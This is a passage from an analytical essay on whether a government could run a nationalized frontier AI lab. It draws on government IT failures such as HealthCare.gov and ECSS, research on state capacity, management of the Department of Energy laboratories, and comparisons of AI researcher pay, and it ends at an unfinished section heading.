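The most widely quoted counts come from the Standish Group, an American consultancy that has surveyed software projects since 1994. It calls a project successful if it finishes roughly on time and on budget with a satisfactory result, "challenged" if it misses on one of these, and failed if its owner abandons it. HealthCare.gov would presumably count as challenged and ECSS as failed. According to one Standish figure, popular with reformers inside the US government, only 13% of government software projects costing more than $6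 million succeed. Another set of Standish figures, published by the magazine Computerworld just after the HealthCare.gov launch, covers 3,555 projects from 2003 to 2012 with labour costs of at least $10 million. Of these, 6.4% succeeded, 52% were challenged and 41.4% failed.

A New York Times opinion piece that month turned the second figure into a claim that 94% of large *federal* projects had been unsuccessful. Computerworld had described the sample only as large projects, and if it included private ones, the figure doesn't show how government projects in particular performed. Standish does not publish its data, and Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold pointed out in a 2006 review that it had asked executives to share stories of failure for its original survey. Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, objected that Standish's categories measure the accuracy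 of forecasts. By that measure, an organisation that sets ambitious targets will look less competent than one that pads its budgets, even if it builds better software for less money.

GAO put the growth in ECSS's estimated cost at 75%, but the programme manager put it at 34%, because the two estimates he was comparing allowed for different amounts of risk. Aronin and colleagues had no benchmark for judging whether either figure was unusually large.

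In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier, who study large projects at Oxford, reported an average cost overrun of 27% across 1,471 IT projects. But one project in six cost about three times its budget and took nearly 70% longer than planned. In a later paper, they looked at 1,355 public-sector projects. The typical one kept to its budget and took about a quarter longer than expected, while 18% overspent by more than 25%.

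These figures are more informative than Standish's, but they cover only organisations that keep usable records and agree to share them, and a project can meet its budget and still be useless. The typical public project in them kept to its budget, which suggests that a government's reputation comes largely from a minority of terrible projects, such as HealthCare.gov and ECSS.

GAO provides the most authoritative recent evidence on the US government, but it doesn't give a failure rate. It has kept IT purchasing on its list of high-risk federal activities since 2015. In January 2025 it reported that it had made nearly 1,900 recommendations on federal IT purchasing since 2010 and that agencies had yet to carry out more than 400 of them. Its auditors mostly examine large programmes or ones that Congress is worried about, and they don't audit private companies for comparison. Their reports are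 therefore good evidence that the problems persist, but much weaker evidence that the problems are specific to government.

### Comparisons with private companies

Flyvbjerg and Budzier found little difference between the public agencies and the private companies in their sample. But public agencies ran 92% of the projects, which leaves only about 120 private ones, so a moderate gap would be hard to detect. The study's leading example of a disaster came from a private company, Levi Strauss, which began an ERP project with a budget of about $5 million. The project's troubles led to a charge of $192.5 million against earnings in 2008.

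Bliss makes a similar comparison in his memo on ECSS. He writes that business publications in the 1990s described two-thirds of costly private ERP projects as unsuccessful, so these projects are hard for any organisation. This evidence is second-hand and has the same problems of definition as the Standish figures. But a small survey of Norwegian software companies by Moløkken-Østvold and colleagues in the mid-2000s found larger overruns on projects for public clients than for private ones.

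Few good studies compare public and private projects of similar size, and size strongly affects how projects turn out. In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's public-sector data, each extra year of duration added about four percentage points to the average cost risk. Governments run unusually large projects, must serve everyone who is legally entitled, and often have to keep old systems running while they replace them. Their raw failure rate would therefore be higher than a typical company's even if their managers were equally good.

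But adjusting for size can also excuse governments too readily. The Air Force conservatively estimated that ECSS was 28 times larger, counted by its connections to other systems, than any ERP already built or then under construction. A company might have refused a project that big, or started with pilots as the Navy did. If choosing impossible projects is one way governments fail, comparing projects of equal size will miss it.

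The comparison is harder still because inspectors general publish their findings about agencies, while a company can write off a failed system in one line of its accounts. A company that fails badly and often may also go bankrupt and drop out of the sample, while CMS and the Air Force continue to operate. The evidence suggests that government has at most a modest disadvantage, partly explained by the size of its projects. It does not show that governments are failing at something companies usually do well.

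Even a firm answer would only show how governments compare with average companies. A typical retailer or bank could not run a frontier lab either, whatever its record with software. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies a state might take over, are exceptional.

### Why a common failure is weak evidence

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a given state could run a good lab, then learns that the state has a poor delivery record. How far they should lower that estimate depends on how common poor records are both among states that could run a good lab and among states that could not. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

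Suppose there are 200 states, and 100 of them could run a good lab. If software is hard for everybody, 80 of the capable states and 90 of the incapable ones might have poor records. Then 80 of the 170 states with poor records, or 47%, are capable. If capable states usually manage their software well, only 30 of them might have poor records, compared with 90 of the incapable ones. Then 30 of the 120 states with poor records, or 25%, are capable.

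| Invented case | Capable states with poor records | Incapable states with poor records | Chance of a good lab after a poor record | Chance of a good lab after a good record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor records are common everywhere | 80% | 90% | 47% | 67% |
| Poor records are mostly a mark of incapable states | 30% | 90% | 25% | 88% |

The share of incapable states with a poor record is the same in both cases. The answer changes because the share of capable states with a poor record differs, and the website argument leaves that share out. The table also shows that where poor records are common, a good record is more informative than a poor one because it is rarer. The good record of a country such as Estonia, known for its online services, might therefore justify raising our estimate of its ability by more than the United States' poor record justifies lowering our estimate of its own.

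A "poor record" can also mean either a few notorious failures, which many people who make the argument have in mind, or a high failure rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two governments each run 100 large projects, and that one in 20 of the first government's projects goes badly wrong and one in five of the second's. If the projects are independent, each government has a more than 99% chance of at least one disaster. Critics could almost certainly cite a failure like HealthCare.gov against either government, although the second fails four times as often. Failure rates would distinguish the two, but calculating them requires counting the successes too.

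The rates above suggest that large software projects often go wrong in private companies as well as governments. This only partly supports the case with the smaller drop, to 47%, because the example compares states that could run a good lab with states that could not, rather than governments with companies. Those states' records could still differ widely if some general ability made a state good at both software and research.

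### One kind of capacity or several

Political scientists use the term "state capacity" for a government's ability to carry out its decisions. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman asked whether it was one thing or several. They began with three components that other scholars had proposed: raising revenue, maintaining order and control over territory, and administering policy competently. They then used a statistical model to look for underlying traits in about twenty indicators, covering 177 countries over more than half a century.

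States that collect taxes well also tend to keep order and administer well. The available indicators could not cleanly separate these components, so Hanson and Sigman produced a single general score. This is the best evidence for treating competence as almost one trait, as Nighohossian tends to do. It would also favour the larger drop in the invented example, since a state that can't deliver software would probably be worse at other things too.

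But Hanson and Sigman's scale runs from collapsed states to the richest democracies, and a correlation across that whole range can be strong even if it tells little about countries near the top. Height and skill at basketball are correlated among people in general, but height is a poor guide to which professional will play best. Only a few rich or very large states could pay for a frontier lab at all. Most of them score fairly high on general capacity, and it is unclear whether small differences between them in online services predict anything about research. Hanson and Sigman's indicators also do not measure scientific work, so their results leave open whether research ability rises with the general score or is partly separate from it.

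A national score also averages over agencies that can differ greatly. In *Governance Indicators and the Level of Analysis Problem* (2013), Daniel Gingerich surveyed public employees in Bolivia, Brazil and Chile about corruption and political interference at work. Agencies within one country often differed more than the countries' averages did. Katherine Bersch, Sérgio Praça and Matthew Taylor compared the capacity and political independence of Brazil's main federal agencies and found a few high-quality agencies alongside much weaker ones.

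The American cases fit this pattern. The Navy and the Air Force were in the same department and bought the same kind of software, but got different results. CMS introduced Medicare's drug coverage without a systems integrator, but later could not manage HealthCare.gov that way. If agencies differ this much in the same kind of work, a forecast for a lab should draw on the record of the agency that would own it, as Lockwood did when he looked at the Energy Department's supercomputers. The national record would matter mainly for the rules that all agencies share.

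### Digital services and AI models by country

If countries that are good at public software were also good at AI, one might expect those with excellent online services to produce many leading models. The table is a rough check of this, using two published measures. The first is the United Nations' 2024 ranking of its members' digital government, which combines online services with telecommunications and education. The second is the number of notable AI models released that year, which Stanford University's AI Index counts by the country of the organisation that built them.

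| Country | UN digital government rank, 2024 | Notable AI models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Estonia | 2 | 0 |
| Singapore | 3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 4 | 1 |
| United States | 19 | 40 |
| China | 35 | 15 |

The three highest-ranked countries had no notable models, and the two that produced most of the world's notable models ranked far lower. The failure of HealthCare.gov did not prevent the United States from leading in AI. But opponents of nationalization make a somewhat different inference, and six countries chosen to show the contrast cannot establish a general relationship.

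Three confounders make the comparison even less informative. The first is market size. An American or Chinese developer can hope to recover the cost of a large training run in its huge home market, while Estonia has about 1.4 million people. A small population may also make public services easier to build. The second is wealth. Richer countries can afford better networks and schools, which raise their place in the UN ranking, but leading models depend on the total amount of money available to investors, and small rich countries have less of it. The third, and the most serious for this question, is that private firms built most of the models in Stanford's count, so the table shows where companies succeed and gives almost no evidence of what their governments could do.

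A proper test would need state-run labs, but few exist, and states differ as much in what they spend on them as in how well they manage.

### Which case is nearer the truth

The evidence supports an estimate closer to 47% than to 25%, but it does not justify exactly 47%. Very large software projects go wrong often enough, in companies as well as governments, that many capable states must have poor records. Agencies in one country also differ widely, so a health agency's website is weaker evidence about a laboratory under another department. Hanson and Sigman's results support a lower estimate, because they make it unlikely that software and research ability are completely unrelated. Suppose, as another invented example, that 60% of capable states and 80% of incapable ones have poor records. A starting estimate of 50% would then fall to 43%. A drop of about that size seems reasonable for someone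 who knows only that a rich state's software record is poor.

The investigations found that CMS had lost experienced managers and that the Air Force's buyers lacked enough expertise. An observer can check whether a proposed lab would have the same problems. A state that planned to staff its lab with temporary officials and let a contractor decide what to build would deserve a much lower estimate than 43%. A state that kept an existing lab's researchers and managers in place would avoid both problems, at least at first.

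## Specified services and open-ended experiments

Losing managers or buying without expertise would hurt almost any organisation. Other causes of failure in government software come from the nature of the work, so they would affect a state-run lab only to the extent that its work is similar. Building a benefits system differs from training a model mainly in how much anyone can know about the right result before the work begins.

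### Building a benefits system

An agency that replaces its unemployment benefits software starts from the law. Analysts turn its provisions into rules that a program can apply, such as minimum earnings over the previous year. Programmers write the rules into code and connect the new system to existing records of identity, wages and tax, some of them in decades-old databases. Testers enter made-up claims after working out the correct payment for each by hand. The agency then opens the system to everyone entitled to use it, on a date that legislators may have chosen.

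Since each routine claim has a correct answer, the agency can write down most of what it wants beforehand and check the software against it. Officials may change the requirements halfway through, as they did with HealthCare.gov, but the agency can then check the software against the new ones.

Failure in such a payment system is easy to recognise because people are paid the wrong amount, paid late, or not paid at all. Progress is harder to judge, because a team can finish nine-tenths of the code and still be far from a working service if the parts don't work together. If the agency doesn't test the parts together until the end, it will find most of these problems at once, after years of work.

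An agency can safely cancel a software project only if it has another way to keep the service running. The Air Force was able to cancel its logistics system because the old systems were still running. Canceling costs least when the agency has tried the new software on a few thousand claimants before moving the rest. Someone must also be willing to write off the money already spent, which Air Force officials were slow to do.

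### From an idea to a trained model

A lab's research cycle starts with a guess, such as that a model would learn more from the same amount of compute if the lab removed near-copies of web pages from its training data. To test this, a researcher trains two small models, identical except for that change, and compares how well each predicts text that neither has seen. Because a small difference may be luck, the researcher repeats the comparison with different random starting values. Usually the change doesn't help.

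One round of tests is not enough to separate good ideas from useless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has 400 ideas, of which 20 would help. A small test passes 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the useless ones. Then 16 good ideas and 19 useless ones get through, so more than half of the apparent successes are false. If the lab tests those 35 again at ten times the size, with the same error rates, about 13 good ideas and one useless one remain.

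Suppose also that a full training run uses 5,000 units of compute, a small test 5 and a larger test 50. The two rounds of tests use 3,750 units in total, while trying every idea at full size would use 2 million. The lab has done its job well, even though it dropped 386 of its 400 ideas, including about seven that would have helped. An auditor who counted every dropped idea as a failed project would report a failure rate above 96%.

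Some ideas help a small model and harm a large one, and ideas that work separately may interfere with each other. Researchers therefore combine the survivors, train models of several sizes and fit a curve to the results. A common form is:

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

Here L is the model's prediction error, C is the compute used to train it, and L₀ is the error that no amount of compute would remove. The researchers estimate L₀ and the constants a and b from the smaller runs. If b is 0.1, ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the error by about a fifth. A lab can use the curve to forecast the error of a model much larger than any in the tests, and so judge whether the full run is worth its price. The curve is less useful for predicting what the model will be able to do, because a fall in average error does not show which tasks the model will start to get right.

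During the training run, staff compare the error with the forecast from hour to hour. If the error suddenly jumps, they can go back to a saved copy of the model and continue with different settings. If it stays well above the forecast, managers have to decide whether to carry on. Stopping saves the remaining compute, and the compute already used should not affect the decision. Even a run that goes to plan may produce a model that disappoints customers.

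A lab gets feedback on a single idea within days, on a combination of ideas within weeks, and on a finished model only after months. An experiment succeeds even if it shows that an idea is useless, and fails if a programming error or an unfair comparison leaves the researcher unable to tell whether the idea works. Progress consists largely of getting better at predicting what will work at scale, which is hard to show in a quarterly report.

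Seemay Chou, a co-founder of the research organisation Arcadia Science, argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Experimenting with Science and Structure in Government* (2026) that a real experiment with a new kind of scientific institution could fail, so it needs funders who can accept that. She adds that if every project hedges, none gets far enough from existing practice to test anything new. A benefits agency has good reason to hedge, because its users need their payments on time.

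### Whether managers can see the work and its results

Two theories of public administration bear on whether skill at one of these kinds of work carries over to the other. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, a book of 1989, sorted agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do all day and whether they can observe what comes of it. This gives four types:

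- In a production agency managers can see both, as in an office that pays retirement pensions.
- In a procedural agency they can see the work but not the results. A peacetime army can watch its soldiers drill without knowing whether they would win a war.
- In a craft agency they can see the results but not the work. Generals cannot follow each soldier in battle, but they know who holds the town afterwards.
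- In a coping agency they can see neither, as with much police work and teaching.

Paying routine benefit claims is production work, but judging its success is still partly political. Wilson imagines a welfare department that sends every payment within 24 hours. This pleases one senator but irritates another, because paying so quickly almost certainly means paying people who do not qualify.

*Building* the software is closer to craft. An official who watches a programmer for a week learns little, but everyone can see whether the finished system works. This explains how a government can be good at sending out pensions and bad at commissioning websites, a contrast that Nighohossian noticed but did not explain. It also weakens the claim that the website is irrelevant to AI, because a lab looks like a craft agency too. Outsiders cannot tell which researchers had a good month, but they can compare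 the lab's models with its rivals'.

The resemblance is weaker than it first appears. Managers of a website project know from the start what a good result would be, but struggle to find out in time whether they are getting it. Early research is closer to coping, because when a test fails, a manager may not know whether the idea was bad or the researcher tested it badly. Safety work is procedural, because managers can confirm that staff ran every planned test but cannot observe the harm a model would do after release.

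These types matter because each needs a different kind of management. Where supervisors cannot follow the work, they have to rely on professional pride and a shared sense of purpose, but governments are often tempted to count things instead. *Getting better but feeling worse* (Gregory, 2000) describes how New Zealand's public sector reforms made managers answerable for outputs (the services they delivered) separately from outcomes (the effects on society). Outputs are easier to measure, so agencies had a reason to concentrate on them even where they did little for the outcome. Gregory doubts that this "production" model suits work such as probation, though he does not measure results and grants that financial management improved enormously. A lab that reported its number of experiments each quarter would face the same temptation, since the easiest way to raise the number is to run trivial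 ones.

### How many people, how much judgement, what known method

In *Building State Capability*, Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock classify individual tasks, rather than whole agencies, by asking four questions. Does the task need many people or many transactions? Must the people doing it use judgement about facts that an outsider could not easily check? Are they providing a service or imposing an obligation, such as a tax? Is there an accepted method, or must they innovate?

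The three writers use "logistics" for tasks that many people can do by following a simple script, and they think nothing beats a bureaucracy at these. Citing Wilson, they say that the US Social Security Administration was about as cost-effective at paying pensions as any organisation could be. Tasks that need many people exercising judgement, such as teaching or policing, are harder. The hardest also lack a known method, and the writers call these "wicked hard", after the Boston slang. Tasks that need only a few people form a separate category, which covers policymaking and the work of elite institutions such as research universities, central banks and top hospitals.

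Most of a benefits agency's daily work is logistics, although deciding whether someone left a job for good reason takes judgement and recovering an overpayment imposes an obligation. A lab's research belongs with the work of elite institutions, which Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock describe as resting on perhaps a few hundred core professionals who keep up standards mainly because they care what their peers think of them. They add that many countries have strong elite institutions while much of the rest of the state is dysfunctional or corrupt. If so, bad mass services are weak evidence that a government could not have a good lab. The three also warn that an excellent university does not show that a state can run its schools.

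This observation is made in passing, without a count of how often it holds. The category's boundary is also unclear, because writing benefits software takes far fewer people than paying benefits does and so could count as a concentrated task as well. The method for writing such software is mostly known, so a sceptic can fairly ask why a government that failed with a known method should do better without one.

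The best reply is that different people judge the work. University departments largely set their own standards, while officials, legislators and several contractors shaped HealthCare.gov. A lab would resemble a university department if its researchers decided which experiments to run, but it would resemble the HealthCare.gov project if several offices had to approve them.

The table gives a rough placement of the main tasks in both schemes.

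| Task | By what managers can observe | By people, judgement and method |
|---|---|---|
| Paying routine claims | Production | Logistics |
| Deciding disputed claims | Between production and coping | Many people using judgement |
| Building the benefits software | Craft | Few people, mostly known method |
| Choosing and testing research ideas | Coping at first, craft later | Few people, no settled method |
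| Keeping a training run going | Production | Few people, partly known method |
| Judging whether a model is dangerous | Procedural | Few people, no settled method |
| Serving a finished model to users | Production | Logistics, mostly automated |

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock think the greatest danger is running every task as if it were logistics. In one Indian state, education officials improved every measure of buildings and supplies, yet the public schools lost a million pupils to other providers in less than ten years. For years, a Brazilian labour inspectorate meant to make workplaces safer tracked only its visits and citations, so it could not reward inspectors for preventing accidents.

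### Where the two kinds of work overlap

Good digital teams work in cycles much like a lab's. They release a small version of a service, watch where people give up, change a question or a page and compare the results. They can't learn from a statute whether applicants will understand a form, so they have to test it. Direct File and the Navy's logistics software both began with pilots. A government with many such teams would have managers who are used to dropping ideas that fail. The notorious failures mostly come from projects where teams settled the design on paper and discovered the problems late, so they are evidence about only one way of building software.

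But unlike researchers, these teams know that a working service is possible, because others have built one, and the law sets out what it must do. If a new form confuses people, they can go back to the old one and lose a few weeks. A lab may pursue a promising approach for a year and then learn that no amount of money would make it work.

A training run, by contrast, involves a lot of delivery work. If each chip failed on average once in five years, an invented rate, a run on 20,000 chips would have a failure about every two hours, or nearly 1,000 in 90 days. The chips work in step, so a single failure can halt them all. Engineers have to save the model's state regularly and, after each failure, find the fault, replace the chip and restart, perhaps several times in one night. They also need to catch faults that do not stop the run, such as a chip that returns wrong numbers or a file of training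 data that the system loads twice. A team as short of monitoring tools as the one that launched HealthCare.gov would waste a great deal of expensive compute.

Schedules matter too, because if the chips are ready in March and the data in May, the lab pays for two idle months. Companies that build the model into their products also expect it to answer at any hour. A government's delivery record is relevant evidence for this part of the work, and Lockwood goes too far if he means that general IT offers no lessons for AI. But the record is much weaker evidence of how well the lab would choose its experiments, and reliable engineering cannot make a training run succeed if the idea behind it is bad.

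### How the state manages the research it already pays for

The US Department of Energy's laboratories are better evidence about government research than any website. Contractors operate 16 of the 17 national laboratories. The government is supposed to decide what research the country needs, and the university or company running each laboratory is supposed to decide how to do it. Congress ordered a review in 2014, and the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (2015) found that this division of labour had broken down at many of the laboratories.

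It blamed both sides. Laboratories hid some of their plans and contacts with Congress, and reported problems late. The department stopped trusting them and responded with excessive milestones, budget limits and instructions about how to do the work. Congress had also tightened its control after security, safety and project management failures at some laboratories. People in the system joked that almost anyone in the chain of approval could say no, but only the person at the top could say yes. Each layer added its own safety margin, so the final decision was more cautious than any one official might have wanted.

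Budgets worked similarly. For 2014 Congress made a single appropriation for nuclear weapons work. The commission found that by the time the money reached the laboratories and other sites, the department had divided it into 1,278 separate pots, or 2,369 including money from earlier years. Congress had to approve any move of more than $5 million, or 10% if that was less, between the main categories, and approval took three to six months.

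Restrictions on conference travel are the strongest example of a government-wide habit damaging research. After a scandal over a 2010 conference organised by the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, the White House budget office restricted conference spending throughout the government. Staff at every laboratory the commission visited said the resulting rules discouraged scientists from going to technical conferences. Many scientists stopped submitting papers because they could not be sure of permission to attend. The department relaxed its rules in August 2015. A nationalized lab would also be exposed to restrictions prompted by scandals in which its scientists had no part.

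The National Energy Technology Laboratory, the only one of the laboratories run by federal employees, had not consistently matched the best of the others, and the commission thought a contractor might do better. But only about 10% of the laboratory's money paid for its own research, and the rest went to managing programmes and contracts, so federal management may not be the cause. Its research output also rose markedly while it worked with a group of nearby universities.

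Other parts of the department managed research well. The Office of Science, which oversees ten laboratories, asked outside scientists to compare its grants side by side, and in 2013 its nuclear physics programme phased out about a quarter of the least competitive ones. The office for energy efficiency doubled the size of its laboratory projects and halved their number. It also cut milestones to one a quarter and decided every 12 to 18 months whether to continue each project. Laboratory directors could spend up to 6% of their budgets, the limit Congress set at the time, on ideas from their own researchers. At the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, $484,000 of this money helped prepare for a $250 million research institute and a $500 million contract with BP. This is a hand-picked success, but it shows a state-owned laboratory paying for many small tests to find a few large projects, as a frontier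 lab does.

More than 50 earlier reviews over four decades had made criticisms strikingly similar to the commission's without producing comprehensive reform. In February 2016 the department published a formal response largely agreeing with the commission's findings (Ambrose, 2016, *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs*). By then it had begun to trim its contract requirements and include the laboratories in its planning. Pacific Northwest and Brookhaven already had much better relations with their overseers than ten years before, so a damaged relationship can recover.

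The commissioners visited all 17 laboratories and collected figures on inspections and budgets, but they relied heavily on interviews, and people who are inspected have a reason to complain about it. They did not estimate how much research the country lost to intrusive oversight. They also concluded that the laboratories were very valuable, so decades of such oversight had made them less efficient without ruining them.

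### Which habits would slow an experimental lab

Fixed requirements suit a benefits system because the law has already set them. A research team that must promise a particular result a year ahead will choose one it is sure of reaching. It may also keep pursuing an idea that no longer looks promising, because the contract lists it as a milestone. The energy efficiency office funds larger projects, sets few milestones and regularly decides whether to continue. This method would do less damage, although 12 months between decisions is a very long time in AI.

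Under yearly budgets, most federal agencies also gain nothing by being frugal, Wilson explains, because they have to return unspent money to the Treasury after 30 September. A lab under this rule would be tempted to start its training run in September, even if its small tests had not finished. If new evidence suggested moving money between projects, waiting three to six months for approval would take as long as 6 to 13 rounds of two-week experiments. Wilson notes that legislators, not bureaucrats, impose most such rules, and that many officials dislike them as much as the public does. A lab's director could not waive the rules, but Congress could, and it has already let some government corporations, including the Tennessee Valley Authority, keep their surpluses.

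Auditing each step would probably do the most harm. If five offices must approve an unusual experiment, and each independently approves nine in ten, only 59% of such experiments go ahead, and researchers will soon stop proposing them. Lockwood, drawing on his years in government supercomputing, complains that oversight already makes such programmes less agile and expects that bringing them fully inside the government would make this worse. More information does not necessarily give overseers more control. According to Gregory, New Zealand's State Services Commission concluded in 1999 that layers of reporting had made it hard for ministers to get an overview of how a department was doing.

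Individual approval can be harmless when it is quick. The Energy Department reviewed every project that laboratory directors paid for from their own funds, and the commission reported that neither the laboratories nor headquarters found this a burden. The value of a review also depends on how serious a mistake would be. A small experiment that fails wastes a few days of compute, so checking it beforehand is rarely worthwhile. A mistake in a full training run or in the release of a dangerous model would be more serious, and a single careful review beforehand would delay the lab very little.

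It is uncertain how much freedom a government would allow. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, rejected the commission's main message in *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight*. It accepted that red tape might be hurting some laboratories but argued that others still needed robust supervision, citing the three that work on nuclear weapons. The commission's co-chairs told a House subcommittee that relations with the department tended to be less "broken" at the Office of Science's laboratories, E&E News reported. A government that took over a frontier lab because it considered AI a matter of national security would probably treat it more like a weapons laboratory than a physics institute, and would then have to work hard to exempt small experiments from the approvals.

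## A few hundred researchers or a broad workforce

Even with full freedom to experiment, a state-run lab would need people who know which experiments to run. Investigators also found shortages of expertise in the HealthCare.gov and Air Force logistics projects, but those projects lacked programme managers, software buyers and engineers experienced in connecting large databases. Many people have these skills, and a rich country can usually hire them. Frontier labs compete for a much smaller group of researchers, offering pay far above any civil-service scale.

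### Who each kind of project depends on

A large IT programme divides its work among many people with common skills. Thirty-three companies held contracts for HealthCare.gov. If a programmer leaves, the contractor can find another, and the loss delays one component. The programme runs into serious problems when many people leave, or when nobody who remains understands how the parts fit together.

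A lab needs a broad workforce too. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the start of 2025 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which draws on the company's filing for a stock-market listing. Many of these people keep chips running, guard secrets, handle contracts or sell the product, and a government could hire for most of those jobs the way it hires now.

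The direction of the research depends on far fewer people. Aschenbrenner guessed that the core team of a national project would number a few hundred, but big companies give many more people the title of researcher. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures from the data firm People in AI cited in 宁明亮Seerning (2026), *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on AI pay. The few hundred must be a core within a larger research staff, and outsiders would struggle to identify its members.

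Rival labs evidently think they can identify the researchers who matter most. In the summer of 2025 Meta offered senior researchers at other labs packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases up to $1 billion. More than 20 OpenAI employees left for Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. They were about half a percent of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 staff. OpenAI responded by giving some researchers and engineers one-off bonuses, a few of them worth millions, and by dropping a rule that made new employees wait six months before they began to earn their shares. Losing the same share of staff would hardly affect a benefits agency.

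The Chinese commentary explains such prices by what the buyer could lose. If a badly chosen setting crashes a training run on tens of thousands of chips, a few days of wasted electricity and hardware can cost tens of millions of yuan (several million dollars), so preventing one crash may justify a researcher's very large salary. On this account, companies pay the premium for whichever skill is scarcest at the moment, and only while they have the cash to bid for it.

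### What one senior researcher would give up

Most professional employees of the US government are paid on the General Schedule, which stops a little below $200,000 a year. For a few critical posts that are hard to fill, an agency can ask for an exemption that allows about $250,000, or more with the president's approval. In Britain, most new public salaries above £150,000 have for years needed a Treasury minister's approval. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. More than half of that maximum is a technical allowance added to an ordinary civil-service salary.

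Some of OpenAI's salaries are public because American employers have to state the pay of staff they hire from abroad. Starting salaries for its research scientists range from $245,000 to $685,000 a year before any shares, according to Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed*. The Wall Street Journal puts shares at an average of $1.5 million per employee. Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) reports that the 2025 accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary show £87.4 million in wages and £167.8 million in share awards for an average of 110 staff, or about £795,000 in wages and £1.5 million in shares each.

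The table compares the offers a senior researcher might get in each country. It uses the top of OpenAI's American salary range, the London average, and the highest pay a government could normally offer.

| Employer | Salary | Shares per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, United States | $685,000 | $1.5 million | $2.2 million |
| US government, ordinary ceiling | about $197,000 | none | about $197,000 |
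| US government, critical post | about $250,000 | none | about $250,000 |
| OpenAI, London | £795,000 | £1.5 million | £2.3 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, top advertised rate | about £145,000 | none | about £145,000 |

The researcher's salary alone would be about three and a half times the ordinary federal pay ceiling in the United States, and five and a half times the institute's top rate in London. With shares, total pay would be about 11 and 16 times those amounts. A public pension would narrow the gap a little.

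The share figures may overstate what staff receive, because the accounts record the cost of the awards and staff cannot yet sell most of them, as Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026) points out. For a researcher who valued the shares at half their stated worth, the multiples would be about 7 and 11. But the averages also include sales and administrative staff, who presumably get fewer shares. Pay for the most senior researchers has risen by 50% since 2022 and in some cases passes $10 million a year, according to Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). The table therefore probably understates the pay gap for the people a new public lab would most want.

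A government could raise salaries at a public lab by changing a rule, but it has no shares to give. Anthropic's personnel costs came to $1.711 billion in a single quarter, or about $108,000 per employee per month, and shares accounted for nearly two-thirds of that, according to Hale (2026) in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. At the end of June, the shares covered by the company's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than the option holders would have to pay for them. The company's filing does not show how unevenly this gain is divided among the holders, and much of it may never become cash.

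A state that could afford a frontier lab's chips could also afford to match private pay. If a lab paid 300 researchers the American total in the table instead of the federal ceiling, it would spend about $600 million more each year. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. About half of that falls due by 2030, which is more than $100 billion a year. The extra pay would be less than 1% of that annual amount.

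Such salaries would be much harder to defend in public. Lockwood asks how a government could justify paying AI staff more than the president, who earns $400,000, for work that officials partly dictate and that competes with private companies. One American precedent is the Tennessee Valley Authority, which sets its own pay and whose chief executive has earned several million dollars in a year. But when President Trump removed the authority's chairman in 2020, he also attacked the chief executive's pay as excessive. Congress can exempt an agency from federal pay limits, but a later politician can easily campaign against the exemption.

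### Pay, mission and culture

Lockwood lists three things a government must offer before AI experts stop leaving it for companies: competitive total compensation, a clear and compelling mission, and a culture that supports the best performers. He is most specific about culture, complaining that a poor performer in government may keep a salary for life without any important duties. He writes that one such colleague can spoil a team, and its managers can do little about it.

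He gives no figures for departures, but Meta's turnover supports his view that money is not enough. The company made some of the highest offers in the industry and still lost slightly more research scientists than it hired. In the same data, the median researcher at Anthropic has been employed for only 0.8 years, but this does not by itself show a retention problem, because Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% in a year. A team that grows from 100 to 250 has at least 150 members who arrived in the past year, so its median tenure would be under a year even if nobody had left.

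Sitaraman and Pascal count on the mission instead, predicting "a more affordable mission-driven staff" in a passage that Lockwood quotes. Lockwood says there is no such thing in AI, although he believes in the mission more than most people in large technology companies do. The two sides may be talking about different people. A mission will not make the average OpenAI researcher cheap, but a public lab needs only a few hundred willing researchers. Some have already made enough from shares to care less about their next salary, and others are unhappy where they are. Infobae mentions an OpenAI safety official who resigned in October 2026 and called the company's internal culture "broken".

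Schneier and Sanders would pay civil-service rates and let dissatisfied researchers leave. They assume that investors have already abandoned OpenAI and Anthropic. On the Chinese commentary's theory, researchers' pay should then fall, but it might not fall far. Google and Meta pay researchers from the profits of their other businesses, and the four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026. If the two labs failed, these companies could still have the money to hire the labs' best researchers for more than the government was willing to pay. Civil-service pay would be competitive only after an industry-wide slump.

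In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger also attributed companies' advantage in talent to investors, who pay for high salaries because they expect enormous profits from AI. He said a government could not easily or quickly catch up, and advised Canada to begin by regulating the companies and demanding more information from them.

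### Two governments that hired AI researchers

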